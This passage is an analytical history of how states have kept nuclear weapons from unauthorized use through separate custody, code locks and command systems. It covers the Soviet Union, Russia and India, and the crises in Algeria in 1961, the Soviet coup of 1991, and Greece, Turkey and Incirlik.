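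Russia also had no practical way to seize the warheads back, since that would have meant attacking a state with hundreds of thousands of troops, so it negotiated instead. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads in return for fuel for its power plants, which Russia would supply and the United States would help to pay for. That December, Russia, Britain and the United States signed security assurances for Ukraine. The codes kept the weapons from becoming an immediate military threat while the governments bargained, but Ukraine still used its possession of the weapons to obtain compensation and recognition as an heir to the Soviet Union.

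### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be the results of a test in which a weapons laboratory received several late-model weapons, their drawings and plenty of time, but no codes. The team would need to include people who had not designed the lock. A useful report would give how many weapons the team ruined, whether it got any to the point where they could have detonated, and how long this took. Anderson's account suggests that American agencies have run tests of this kind, but a government has good reasons to keep the results secret, since a report of success would help thieves and even a report of failure might reveal what the testers had tried.

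To judge the Ukrainian case, historians would need to know whether any institute there worked on the codes and where the blocking devices were. Russian technical assessments from 1992 and 1993 might contain both answers. If the assessments showed that Ukrainian engineers had tried for a year and failed, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that locks can stop a capable state. Evidence that the engineers had defeated the lock on even one warhead would support Blair's view that a lock only delays whoever holds the weapon.

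## Whether ready missiles require locks: the Soviet Union and India

Separate custody works while warheads are in storage. Once technicians fit a warhead to a missile that is ready to fire, a custodian in another organization has nothing left to withhold. The state must then restrain the launch crew in some other way or trust it. The Soviet Union faced this choice in the second half of the 1960s, when it began keeping missiles ready in underground silos, and India may be facing it now.

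A lock barely delays the launch of a ready missile, because the enabling code can travel with the authorization message. A custodian may need hours or days to fetch a warhead and fit it. A government that wants to launch within minutes can therefore use locks, but it cannot leave its warheads with a custodian at a distant store. Ready missiles do not strictly need locks, however. American submarines carried ready missiles without locks before 1997, and British submarines still do.

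### Soviet warheads in storage

In the first decade of the Soviet arsenal, the weapons industry stored the bombs as components and, when necessary, assembled them and delivered them to the troops. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, infers that releasing them would have required a joint decision by political and military leaders.

Some Western accounts say that officers of the KGB, the state security service, also helped guard the warheads, but historians dispute how large their role was. Podvig names no KGB custodian, and De Andreis and Calogero (1995), in *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy*, say the KGB's task was to secure communications for the nuclear forces.

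In 1958 a new branch of the Defense Ministry, the 12th Main Directorate, took over the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. It kept them in storage sites controlled by its own troops. Soviet bombers did not stand alert with nuclear weapons on board, and the early ballistic missiles were on duty without warheads. If an order came to use the weapons, the directorate's troops would remove them from storage, take them to an agreed point, and fit them to the missiles or load them onto the aircraft.

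Unlike the American Atomic Energy Commission, which was a civilian agency, the directorate's custodians answered to the defense minister, as did the missile crews. This arrangement could stop a disobedient bomber regiment, which had no warheads of its own, but it offered little protection against the ministry's leaders.

Units checked the authorization codes in a release order against codes that the General Staff had distributed in advance. The codes showed whether the order was genuine but did not unlock anything. The physical obstacle to misuse was the distance between the warhead and the missile, and anyone attempting it would also have had to persuade the warhead's guards.

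The navy was an exception from the start. Nuclear torpedoes and the early naval missiles entered service in the late 1950s, and once the weapons were on a ship, the directorate handed them over to the crew. Podvig dates blocking devices to much later, so for some years these crews apparently had usable weapons with neither a custodian nor a lock.

### What silo missiles changed

The first Soviet intercontinental missiles could not stay at high readiness for long, so keeping their warheads in storage sacrificed little readiness. Silo missiles could stay ready, and from the second half of the 1960s the directorate's specialists installed the warhead after the missile was in its silo, then transferred custody of the armed missile to its crew. The custodians still handled warheads during installation and maintenance, but a launch no longer required their participation.

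At first the Soviet Union had no special system for controlling these missiles. The General Staff would have sent a launch order over the ordinary military communications network. Podvig writes that Soviet planners gave little attention to command procedures in the 1960s because they assumed they would have time in a crisis to raise readiness, send orders and, if necessary, delegate the authority to launch.

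This changed after rival missile designers quarreled over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war". A government commission recommended that the Soviet Union plan to absorb a nuclear attack and then retaliate. This plan required missiles in hardened silos and a command system that would still work after the first explosions.

The designers of that system also had to prevent unauthorized launches. Gennady Khromov, an official who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission, told Podvig that the designers wanted the probability of such a launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This was a design goal, not a measurement. Engineers can estimate a circuit's failure rate but have no similar way to estimate how often officers will conspire.

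In the resulting system, the equipment cannot carry out a launch order in peacetime. National leaders must first issue a preliminary command. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a book that Podvig edited, explains that this command connects the links of the control network so that the network can transmit a launch order. According to the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, Podvig's research site, it also makes a launch physically possible, "presumably by removing some safety locks". The launch order follows separately, with a code that proves it is genuine and codes that release the weapons.

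Splitting the process in two lets leaders prepare for a launch without ordering one, so they have done nothing irreversible if an alarm turns out to be false. In peacetime, a crew that wants to fire without orders has neither the codes nor a working connection.

The Soviet Union also had an answer to General Lemnitzer's objection that locks would disarm troops cut off from headquarters. It built reserve command posts and several communication channels, including a system called Perimeter. After an attack, Perimeter's command rockets would fly over the missile fields and transmit the launch order and authorization codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Silo missiles could then launch even if their crews did nothing.

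Perimeter was an expensive way to keep missiles locked while preserving the ability to retaliate, and it gave central command posts the physical ability to launch missiles without their crews. A state with fewer resources would have to either accept a greater risk that the codes never arrive or leave copies with the people the locks are meant to restrain.

### When the locks arrived

Sources disagree about when the Soviet Union adopted electronic locks. Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on the Soviet military, and several others held that it had done so by the late 1960s. V. F. Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wrote in an article that strategic missiles were locked. Podvig writes that the weapons of the late 1950s had no blocking devices, which came "much later". Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, held that the Soviets relied on people watching people.

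Podvig and Meyer may not contradict each other, because Podvig is describing the years around 1958, and a lock introduced ten years afterward could fairly count as much later. American officials had told Moscow about their own locks, so Soviet designers did not have to invent the idea.

However, the rest of Podvig's account makes a fully working system in the late 1960s less likely. A lock needs a way to store codes and deliver them in a war. The Soviet Union began its first serious study of nuclear strategy only in the second half of the 1960s, and the new command system came out of that study. Meyer could still be right about the hardware. American Minuteman missiles had a coded lock for years before it restrained their crews, and the same could have been true of Soviet missiles.

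The difference between launch locks and warhead locks might explain more of the disagreement. Tolubko was writing about missiles, while Podvig compares the blocking devices he describes to American PALs, which are attached to the weapon itself. Both men could be right if the Soviet Union first put locks on its launch systems and later in its warheads. This is plausible, but Podvig does not date the devices or say where they were.

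Later descriptions also leave unclear where the locks were. De Andreis and Calogero first describe coded switches that prevent a weapon from being armed, which would be warhead locks. They then explain that crews need the codes to launch a ballistic missile and that a flight sensor arms the warhead, which fits a launch lock.

Bruce Blair, quoted by De Andreis and Calogero, gives the most detailed account. Crews of intercontinental missiles had to receive a preliminary command and then further codes, including a 12-digit key, before they could fire any of the ten missiles in their group. The system shut them out after three failed tries to enter the codes, and it also locked itself again after a certain time.

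Blair was describing a launch lock, since the codes unblocked a whole group of missiles. The best-documented Soviet lock therefore kept a crew from launching without permission, as the missile's custodian had done before missiles were placed in silos. Like other launch locks, it would have stayed behind if someone had taken the warhead away.

None of this reconciles Reed's account with the others, because having people watch one another is a different method from using locks. His description fits the weapons of the 1950s and probably some old tactical weapons much later, but it is hard to accept for strategic missiles by 1991. Norris, drawing on several Soviet accounts, reported that all strategic weapons had electronic locks, and De Andreis and Calogero believed that this included submarine missiles.

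Reed was right that the Soviet Union also depended heavily on people. At least three people took part in a launch from a missile control center, compared with two in an American Minuteman crew. Any unauthorized attempt triggered an automatic report to a central command post near Moscow, where officers could deactivate the missiles. The lock gave those officers time to intervene.

An error in the mid-1970s showed that people in the system could recognize a mistaken order, which a lock cannot do. A technical malfunction sent the missile forces' command centers an order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centers obeyed. The others recognized the mistake and did not follow the standard procedure. The order was not to launch, and the same independence could have been a problem in a real war.

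### Weapons with fewer locks

The strongest Soviet locks were on strategic weapons. Gennady Pavlov, a Soviet expert on nuclear targeting, told American legislators soon after the failed August 1991 coup that the country's 15,000 tactical weapons had fewer mechanical and electronic locks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991). They were also easier to move. Another Russian source, cited by De Andreis and Calogero, reported that old tactical warheads had unreliable mechanical devices or none at all.

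By contrast, Norris notes that the Soviet military newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* asserted in December 1991 that all tactical weapons had locks against unauthorized use. The newspaper had good reason to be reassuring, because the country was breaking up and foreign governments were worried about Soviet weapons. Its statement could also be true if the newspaper counted a poor mechanical device as a lock. The other two accounts are more convincing because they distinguish between types and ages of weapons.

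The following table shows how custody and locks differed around 1991.

| Soviet weapons | Usual place of the warhead in peacetime | Reported locks |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based strategic missiles | On the missile, with the missile crew | Electronic, with codes from higher command |
| Submarine missiles | On the missile while at sea, with the submarine crew | Electronic, according to De Andreis and Calogero |
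| Weapons for heavy bombers | In storage, with the 12th Main Directorate | Electronic, according to Norris |
| Tactical weapons | Mostly in storage, with the 12th Main Directorate; some on ships | Uneven, and perhaps missing on the oldest |

Locks were weakest on the weapons that mostly remained in separate custody. This would make sense if Soviet planners saw locks and custody as partial substitutes and first improved the locks on weapons that no longer had custodians. But tactical weapons were also numerous and varied, and some were old, so their locks may have been weak simply because refitting them would have been slow and expensive. Heavy bomber weapons also fit the substitution explanation poorly, since they had both locks and custodians.

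The Soviet Union put locks on missiles operated by its own crews, whereas the United States put its first PALs on weapons near allied troops. De Andreis and Calogero attribute the strict Soviet controls to a centralized and "over-suspicious" leadership.

For tactical weapons, separate guards made up for some of the weakness of the locks. Norris points out that the troops who guarded the bunkers belonged to a different organization from those who would fire the weapons, so the two groups would have had to conspire to misuse a weapon. Each weapon reportedly sat on a sensor that would raise an alarm and signal central command if anyone moved it improperly. The special trucks reportedly would not run until the driver entered a secret code.

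### How Russia stores warheads today

Russia still keeps its non-strategic warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project counts twelve large national storage sites and about 35 smaller ones that serve particular bases or regions. The storage site in the Kaliningrad region is more than 1,000 kilometers from its national site, while the warhead store at the Soltsy air base is on the base, inside its own security perimeter.

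Storing the warheads nearby saves time without giving the air crews custody of them. Unlike the few American civilians who lived on military bases in the 1950s, the 12th Main Directorate has its own troops, vehicles and equipment, so it depends less on the unit it is supposed to restrain.

If the forces receive an order to raise their readiness, the directorate's troops load the warheads, still in their containers, onto special trucks. They take bombs and air-launched missiles to a designated part of the air base, where they finish any assembly. They keep custody of the weapons until they load them onto an aircraft ready to take off. For ground-launched missiles, they appear to meet the missile unit away from its base and fit the warheads there. The same principles seem to apply to Russia's heavy bombers.

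The directorate can probably keep warheads outside their stores for days, and perhaps for weeks. Russia could therefore bring a regiment close to readiness during a crisis without giving it the warheads. This would not work for a missile that must always be ready to fire within minutes, because the final transfer takes too long.

### India's separated arsenal

India's separation of warheads and missiles went further in that civilian scientific agencies, rather than the armed forces, reportedly held the warheads or their nuclear cores. As with the American bombs of the late 1940s, misuse would have required help from outside the military.

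After India's nuclear tests in 1998, the analyst Ashley Tellis called the country's posture a "recessed deterrent" because a weapon had to be assembled before it could be launched. According to *Is India Putting Nuclear Warheads to Sea*, an AI-assisted explainer from India's World, the government adopted a formal doctrine in January 2003. India promised not to use nuclear weapons first and described them as political tools for deterrence.

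Separate storage fits that promise, because a country that intends to fire only after an enemy has used nuclear weapons can spend hours assembling its own, provided enough of its weapons survive. Separation also suited civilian leaders who did not trust the military with the weapons. Singh (2026), in *Practice Makes Deterrence*, calls civilian control "overzealous" and notes that analysts blame it for the slow incorporation of nuclear weapons into India's doctrine.

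### Sealed canisters

India has begun storing some land-based missiles in canisters, which are sealed, climate-controlled tubes that also serve as launchers. A canister protects the missile and makes it easier to move. According to South Asian Voices (2026), it also cuts the time needed to launch from hours to minutes. But a custodian cannot easily add a warhead to a missile sealed in its tube.

The political scientist Vipin Narang argued in 2018 that storing missiles in sealed canisters had probably weakened India's practice of keeping warheads separate from its missiles. India's defense research organization had described its Agni-V missile as ready to launch "from anywhere at anytime", and a video of a January 2015 test showed the canister's seal intact until launch. Narang concluded that the picture of a disassembled and unmated Indian force "may no longer be accurate".

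The test is weak evidence about missiles in service. It showed that India could launch from a sealed tube, but test missiles do not carry live nuclear warheads. India might store its canistered missiles with dummy warheads or empty nose sections, and open the canisters in a crisis to fit live warheads. Narang's suspicion is reasonable because this would sacrifice much of the speed that the canister offers, but the ability to store mated missiles does not prove that India does so.

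### Submarines at sea

Submarines make separate custody harder. A missile submarine is useful because an enemy cannot find it, and it would lose this advantage if it had to return to port to collect its warheads. Singh warns that fitting the warheads to the missiles during a crisis would be difficult. An enemy might attack the submarine while it was loading, or see the loading as preparation for war.

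A lone civilian custodian on board could hardly stop the captain and officers from firing unless the custodian controlled some essential part. The custodian would live among the crew for weeks, rely on its radio and have no colleagues nearby.

India commissioned its third missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026). A third submarine makes it easier for India to keep one at sea at all times, because one can patrol while the others are in transit or under repair. The government did not officially announce the commissioning, so little can be inferred from its silence about the submarine's warheads.

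An earlier report had suggested that India was sending mated warheads to sea. In November 2018 Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced the first deterrence patrol by INS Arihant. He did not say how its weapons were stored, but an unnamed former admiral told the Indian news site The Wire that the submarine had carried nuclear-tipped missiles in its launch tubes. Nobody has confirmed his account.

### The 2026 estimates

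In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted some Indian warheads as deployed for the first time. In SIPRI's yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026. They write that India "may have started to deploy a small number" on a single submarine that makes occasional patrols. They estimate that about 12 warheads are on the submarine and 178 are in storage.

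Kristensen and Korda inferred this from India's canisters and submarine patrols, and published no direct evidence of warheads on board. Two years earlier, they had written in *Indian nuclear forces* that these developments suggested India could be moving toward mating some warheads in peacetime. In 2026 they went further and gave a number.

The figure of 12 may come from the submarine's capacity. Singh writes that each of the two older submarines can carry 12 short-range K-15 missiles or four longer-range K-4s. A full load of K-15s with one warhead each would account for the 12. If the researchers got the figure this way, it shows what one submarine could carry and adds no evidence that the warheads were there.

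CAPSS (2026), an Indian defense research center, objects that SIPRI inferred the deployment from naval patterns and that media reports confuse a submarine's normal operation with high alert. This is a fair criticism of the headlines, but a submarine on low alert can still carry mated warheads with no outside custodian. The risk of unauthorized use depends on whether the crew has both the missiles and the warheads, which CAPSS's distinction does not settle.

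According to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026), Hans Kristensen wrote for the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026 that India had probably produced around 190 warheads, more than 160 of them for operational launchers. A warhead counted as being "for" a launcher may not be fitted to it. This later estimate agrees with SIPRI's but is not an independent check on it, because Kristensen is also the first author of the SIPRI chapter, and SIPRI's tables summarize research that he and Korda publish in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

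China has also traditionally stored its warheads separately and may be making a similar change. Kristensen and Korda estimate that perhaps up to 34 of its about 620 warheads were with operational forces in January 2026. In both countries, the reported change affects a small part of the arsenal.

### What could restrain an Indian submarine crew

Singh recommends that India keep warheads mated to missiles during peacetime patrols, build several independent communication systems, and improve how it screens and trains its submariners. He wants civilian leaders to trust the military more. He does not propose a lock, so his plan would rely mainly on carefully chosen crews in place of the civilian custodian.

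South Asian Voices suggests that India could keep political control through PALs, even if it gave a submarine crew the warheads and some authority to retaliate. A code sent from New Delhi would preserve a civilian veto without putting a civilian on the submarine. South Asian Voices offers no evidence that India has fitted such locks.

The main difficulty with locks is that a submarine that could no longer receive a code could not retaliate, which led Britain to do without them. Singh thinks India does not need letters like the British prime minister's, because it is large enough to hide nuclear forces on land and has promised not to strike first.

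His reasoning also supports a lock. If India can count on some legitimate authority surviving to send an order, that authority can also send a code. India might also accept that one submarine would sometimes be unable to fire, since its land-based missiles could still retaliate. The case against a lock is stronger if India comes to depend on its submarines as the only force certain to survive.

### Whether locks replaced the custodians

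The order of events suggests that the Soviet Union ended separate custody of silo missiles because it wanted them ready to launch, not because it had locks for them. The 12th Main Directorate transferred the armed missiles to their crews in the second half of the 1960s, when the new control system was still at an early stage. If effective locks came only in the 1970s, there was neither a custodian nor a lock to prevent an unauthorized launch by the crews for several years. If Meyer's earlier date is right, the lock may have helped make the transfer acceptable. Either way, the lock later replaced the custodian as the means of withholding something the crew needed.

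The Soviet Union kept stored weapons in separate custody even after adding code locks to them. Russia still keeps its non-strategic warheads separate, which suggests that it continues to value guards, who, unlike locks, can keep people away from a weapon. It may also have had less reason to change because it does not need those weapons within minutes.

India has not clearly done either. If the SIPRI estimate is right, about 94 percent of its warheads are still in storage, where separate custody can continue. The rest may have left separate custody without any public sign that a lock replaced it. In that case India would rely on a submarine's officers to refuse an unauthorized launch, much as Britain does.

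## Who holds the codes in a coup or mutiny

A code lock does not stop plotters who already have the codes. A separate agency can refuse to help them, but its head may be one of the plotters. Both problems arose in the Soviet Union in August 1991, when the defense minister and the head of the KGB joined a coup against their president.

### The August 1991 coup

President Mikhail Gorbachev was about to sign a new treaty between the Soviet republics when a group of senior officials, calling themselves the Emergency Committee, tried to stop him and take over the government. They included Vice President Gennady Yanaev, Defense Minister Marshal Dmitry Yazov, and KGB Chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov. General Valentin Varennikov, who commanded the ground forces, took a leading part.

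Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros in Crimea with General Staff officers who carried the Cheget, a briefcase containing a terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, General Mikhail Moiseev, had the other two briefcases. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translated the testimony the officers later gave to Russian prosecutors.

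At 4:32 p.m. on 18 August the officers lost all communications except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, which stopped answering soon after 5 p.m. Their television also went blank. Varennikov had come to press Gorbachev to resign. He told the senior officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, that the lines were supposed to be down and would stay down for 24 hours. Kirillov's direct line to Gorbachev, whose house was about 100 meters away, was also dead. When Kirillov asked the general in charge of the KGB bodyguards what was happening, the general said it was none of his business.

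The next morning the relief crew arrived at the gate unaware of the coup. A KGB border guard officer turned them away and gave them a transistor radio, from which they learned that Gorbachev was supposedly too ill to govern. In Moscow, their commander, Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, was told that a rockslide had damaged the cable. His superiors then ordered the crew back to Moscow, and they flew there that evening in the president's plane with his terminal, which no longer worked because someone had erased its memory.

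The KGB ran the president's telephones, guarded his gates and supplied his bodyguards, so it could cut him off from the briefcase and then let the General Staff remove it, all without breaking any code. Tsypkin concludes that the weakness was political rather than technical, because the officers and their superiors gave way to the KGB out of long habit.

### Whether the plotters could have launched

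Accounts differ on what the plotters could have done with the other two briefcases. Nikolai Sokov discusses this in a chapter of *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* and the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991) give other versions.

| Account | The control system while Gorbachev was cut off | Who could have launched |
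|---|---|---|
| Boldyrev, in his testimony | Losing the president's terminal disabled the whole system | Nobody, through that system |
| Tsypkin | Operators in Moscow deactivated the other two briefcases | The General Staff, in retaliation |
| Sokov | The other two briefcases gained full powers | The defense minister or chief of staff, if the warning system reported an attack |
| Moiseev, in The Moscow Times | He changed the codes, making all three briefcases useless | He said he kept complete control of the arsenal |
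| Roald Sagdeyev, a Soviet space scientist, in the Los Angeles Times | The plotters probably had Gorbachev's codes as well as Yazov's | The chief of staff, by combining the two sets |

Sagdeyev spoke from Washington that same week, before anyone had testified. Moiseev had a motive to say he had kept the weapons away from the plotters, because people suspected him of being one. The Los Angeles Times listed him as a supporter of the coup, then published a correction saying nobody had established this.

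Boldyrev and Sokov may both be partly right. Orders normally may have had to go through the president's terminal, while the General Staff may have had another way to retaliate if he was dead or out of reach. This would fit with what Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission, said: that the General Staff could retaliate without the president's authorization.

It remains unclear whether the plotters could have launched a first strike. The briefcase gave its holder a way to send an authorization message, but the General Staff had the enabling codes, and the men who organized the coup already ran the institutions the briefcase depended on. Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces and that the briefcase was not essential. Time's *Where Was the Black Box?*, an early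 report, therefore exaggerated the importance of Gorbachev's briefcase when it reported that the plotters had the release codes for 76 hours.

### What the officers did

Someone in the defense ministry could still give orders that the nuclear forces obeyed. Sokov writes that on the morning of 19 August the forces went on higher alert for several hours. A submarine commander said that all strategic submarines of the Northern Fleet, even those at the pier, were ready to fire.

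A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk told Sokov that the 12th Main Directorate, the ministry's custodians, loaded nuclear weapons onto his regiment's aircraft for the first time he could remember. The crews received envelopes with target information and codes needed to arm the weapons. This is one man's recollection, but if it is accurate, neither separate custody nor code locks held back the coup's leaders, because the custodians and the aircrews both answered to Yazov and the crews had been given the codes.

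The service commanders were a more independent obstacle. Bruce Blair told American senators a few weeks later that the heads of the navy, the air force and the strategic missile forces had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. According to the Los Angeles Times, he found it "unsettling" that this agreement was the crucial obstacle. Gennady Pavlov, the Soviet targeting expert who testified with him, said the system required these commanders' approval for a launch. If so, the system's designers had intended the commanders to be able to block a launch, though it was still lucky that they were willing to do so.

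Nobody ordered a launch, so the agreement was never tested, and there are reasons to doubt that it would have been enough. The air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup but could not prevent the alert at Khabarovsk, because the order came from above him. Blair told the Los Angeles Times that Soviet leaders could fire some missiles by remote command, bypassing everyone in between. General Yuri Maksimov, who commanded the missile forces, sent mobile missiles back to their garrisons. Historians disagree about whether he wanted to reassure Washington or to keep a closer watch on the crews.

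In this case the leaders and code holders were themselves the danger. The locks still restrained individual missile crews, which would have mattered if the armed forces had split and begun fighting, but they did little to restrain Yazov. The best protection against him was probably that he had no reason to start a nuclear war. Sokov thinks the plotters raised the alert to warn the West not to interfere. Raising it created a risk that each side might misread the other's preparations.

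Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev on 2 September whether he had kept control of the weapons, and was not reassured by the answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

### A test device in Algeria, 1961

Thirty years earlier, rebel French generals came close to obtaining a nuclear device that had no code lock. On the night of 21 April 1961, four generals led by Maurice Challe seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from granting Algeria independence. French technicians were then preparing the country's fourth nuclear test at Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara.

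According to Bruno Tertrais's reconstruction in Sokolski and Tertrais, Challe called General Jean Thiry, a fellow air force general who commanded the tests, and asked him not to detonate his "little bomb", telling him to "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer and apparently hesitated for about a day. The commander of French forces in the Sahara, who had sided with the rebels, was also pressing him to wait.

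Some soldiers at the site openly sympathized with the rebellion. The base commander kept the armored units out in the desert sun, pretending it was an exercise. When it was time to move the device, a heavily guarded convoy left empty while an engineer drove the nuclear components to the test tower in his small Citroën. The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. on 25 April. The generals in Algiers had given up about four hours earlier, but nobody at the site knew.

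Historians dispute whether France hurried the test to keep the device from the rebels. Donald Brennan claimed in 1968 that it did, and others repeated the claim. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher, wrote in 2008 that French officials had convinced him it "never happened". RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), which announced his later history of the revolt, treated it as an open question.

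The schedule shows that the test was hurried. In March the French authorities had ordered it for 24 April or later, then postponed it to 1 May because the device was not ready. After the revolt began, Paris moved it to an earlier date. Sand winds on the morning of the test would normally have caused a delay, but Thiry went ahead. The yield was roughly one kiloton, although the designers had expected between 6 and 18. Participants blamed the weather or unfinished preparations, and either explanation fits a rushed test.

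De Gaulle's motive is less certain. Three men who had worked with him recalled that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais argues that if de Gaulle had feared losing the device, he would have ordered its immediate destruction. But people at Reggan did fear losing it. Jean Viard, who led the technical team, thought the rebels could use it to bargain with Paris, and he urged Thiry to proceed. Jenkins was therefore right to question the story that de Gaulle blew up the bomb in a panic, but wrong to dismiss the whole episode.

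The threat was that an organized group would seize the device, possibly with help from the device's guards. The main safeguard was a form of separate custody. The test organization reported to the defense ministry in Paris and to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and depended on the command in Algiers only for supplies. Thiry therefore had an order from Paris that conflicted with Challe's, and the civilian scientists with him wanted him to obey Paris. The outcome still depended on which order he chose. Gregory Giles, in a commentary on the case, concludes that French control held through good fortune rather than design.

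The rebels would also have had great difficulty detonating the device. Technicians had designed it for automatic assembly inside the tower, about 50 kilometers from where they stored the parts. A lock would have made detonation even harder, but the rebels could still have used the device to bargain, since Paris could not have been sure how long the lock would hold. They could have benefited just by announcing that they had the bomb.

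### Greece and Turkey, 1974 and 1975

In July 1974, American nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey were in danger because the two allies were on the verge of war. The Greek military government had backed a coup in Cyprus, and Turkey had invaded the island. US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger assured the British foreign secretary that the weapons "had been secured", according to documents published by the National Security Archive.

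PALs could have provided only part of that security. The defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly learned during the crisis that many tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. The United States reportedly needed another two years to finish installing the locks.

Greece then withdrew its forces from NATO's military structure, and Turkey closed important American intelligence facilities after Congress cut off military aid, according to a Department of Defense history. In August 1975 Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed the weapons in Turkey with President Gerald Ford. Brown said that during the takeover of American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites.

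If the American officer at a site could not reach his superiors, he could decide for himself whether to open fire. Brown wanted to limit this discretion to an obvious raid. Any custodian who can act on his own judgment may stop a seizure when headquarters is out of reach, but he may also shoot a few lost soldiers and start a fight in which he loses the weapons.

Schlesinger suggested avoiding a "nasty incident" by telling the Turkish government that there had been some mistake and taking the weapons out. Washington had faced this choice before. After the Turkish coup of 1960, congressional staff said that General Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered an evacuation. Norstad replied that officers had only made a routine check of the plans.

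Evacuating weapons too late can expose them to capture. In January 1990, during an uprising in Soviet Azerbaijan, bombers were about to fly nuclear weapons out of an airfield near Baku when a crowd blocked the runway. An anonymous participant told Sokov that armed men were also approaching in trucks or buses. The group's commander fired his bomber's cannon into the concrete, moving the fire toward the crowd until the people scattered, and the aircraft took off.

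In Greece and Turkey, the threat was that the host government, an ally that already surrounded the storage sites, would seize the weapons. American guards protected the weapons, and some of the weapons also had PALs. Brown reported that the Turks had acted "very responsibly", and there is no public evidence that either government tried to take a weapon. Their restraint probably mattered more than any safeguard. Each may have wanted to keep some American goodwill to use against the other.

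### Incirlik, July 2016

In July 2016 the United States had much better protection for its remaining bombs in Turkey. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey* (Woolf, 2016) cites unofficial reports of about 50 at Incirlik Air Base. American forces guarded them in underground vaults inside aircraft shelters, and the bombs reportedly had PALs. No aircraft able to deliver them was based there, so anyone trying to use one would also have had to find a suitable aircraft.

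The Turkish part of the base was nonetheless involved in the coup attempt of 15 July. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) reports that a tanker took off from Incirlik to refuel fighters that the plotters were using to bomb parliament. As the coup collapsed, the Turkish commander of the base, General Bekir Ercan Van, asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, and Turkish police arrested him.

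The base also lost its outside electricity from that night until 22 July, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Power Back at Incirlik, Life Returns to Normal*, and ran on generators in the meantime. *Day or night, 39th SFS shield Incirlik* (Nieves Camacho, 2016) describes American security troops on heightened alert around the clock, sheltering from the heat in the few buildings with power.

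Mutinous troops might have tried to seize the bombs during the night, or the Turkish government might have done so later if it had turned against the United States. Guards and vaults would have been the first defense against mutineers, and the locks would have mattered only if those had failed. Woolf considered a successful theft extremely unlikely, because the thieves would have had to defeat the locks while American and NATO forces were trying to recover the weapon.

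A hostile government would have been a harder problem. It could have surrounded the base, cut off its supplies and closed the airspace, as Turkey briefly did on 16 July. The bombs' locks would then have had to hold until the United States negotiated their return or fought its way in. There is no public sign that either the plotters or the government tried to reach the vaults, so the coup attempt did little to test the safeguards. The United States left the bombs in place, and the National Security Archive still put their number at 50 in October 2019, during another dispute with Turkey.

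### Why the absence of misuse is weak evidence

Nobody misused a nuclear weapon in any of these crises, but this is weak evidence for any single safeguard. Misuse requires both an attempt and the failure of every safeguard that stands in its way:

P(misuse) = P(attempt) × P(all safeguards fail given an attempt)

When the first term is low, a high second term can go unnoticed. Nobody is known to have tried to detonate a weapon without authority in any of the four crises. Challe, who came closest to getting hold of one, only made a telephone call.

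A record without misuse is weak evidence that a lock works, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a historian thinks a certain lock is equally likely to be perfect or useless. In each crisis there is a 1 in 10 chance of an attempt that would succeed if the lock were useless. Four crises are certain to pass without misuse if the lock is perfect, and have about a 66 percent chance (0.9⁴) of doing so if it is useless. Four crises without misuse should therefore raise the historian's confidence that the lock is perfect from 50 percent to only about 60 percent, or to about 55 percent if guards would have stopped half of those attempts anyway.

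Even this assessment overstates the evidence for locks. The Algerian device had no lock and neither, reportedly, did many of the weapons in Greece and Turkey in 1974, so those cases show only that a crisis can end safely without locks. Governments may also have kept worse incidents secret.

Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, in their chapter in Sokolski and Tertrais, suggest that a better way to learn from near misses is to ask how close the event came to disaster, whether what prevented disaster was part of the design, and whether the organization changed anything afterward. By these standards the Algerian case is worrying, because so much depended on one general's hesitation. The Soviet case is harder to judge. When the service commanders agreed to refuse a launch, they were doing their job if Pavlov was right that a launch required their approval, but improvising if he was wrong.

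### A ruler who fears his own officers

Keeping the codes in the capital protects a ruler well against a distant mutiny. But the ruler still depends on the officers who carry his briefcase, the technicians who store the codes and the people who operate the telephones. Centralizing the codes shifts power from thousands of people in the field to a few people near the ruler. By Sokov's count, three men were enough to take control from Gorbachev: the KGB chairman, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

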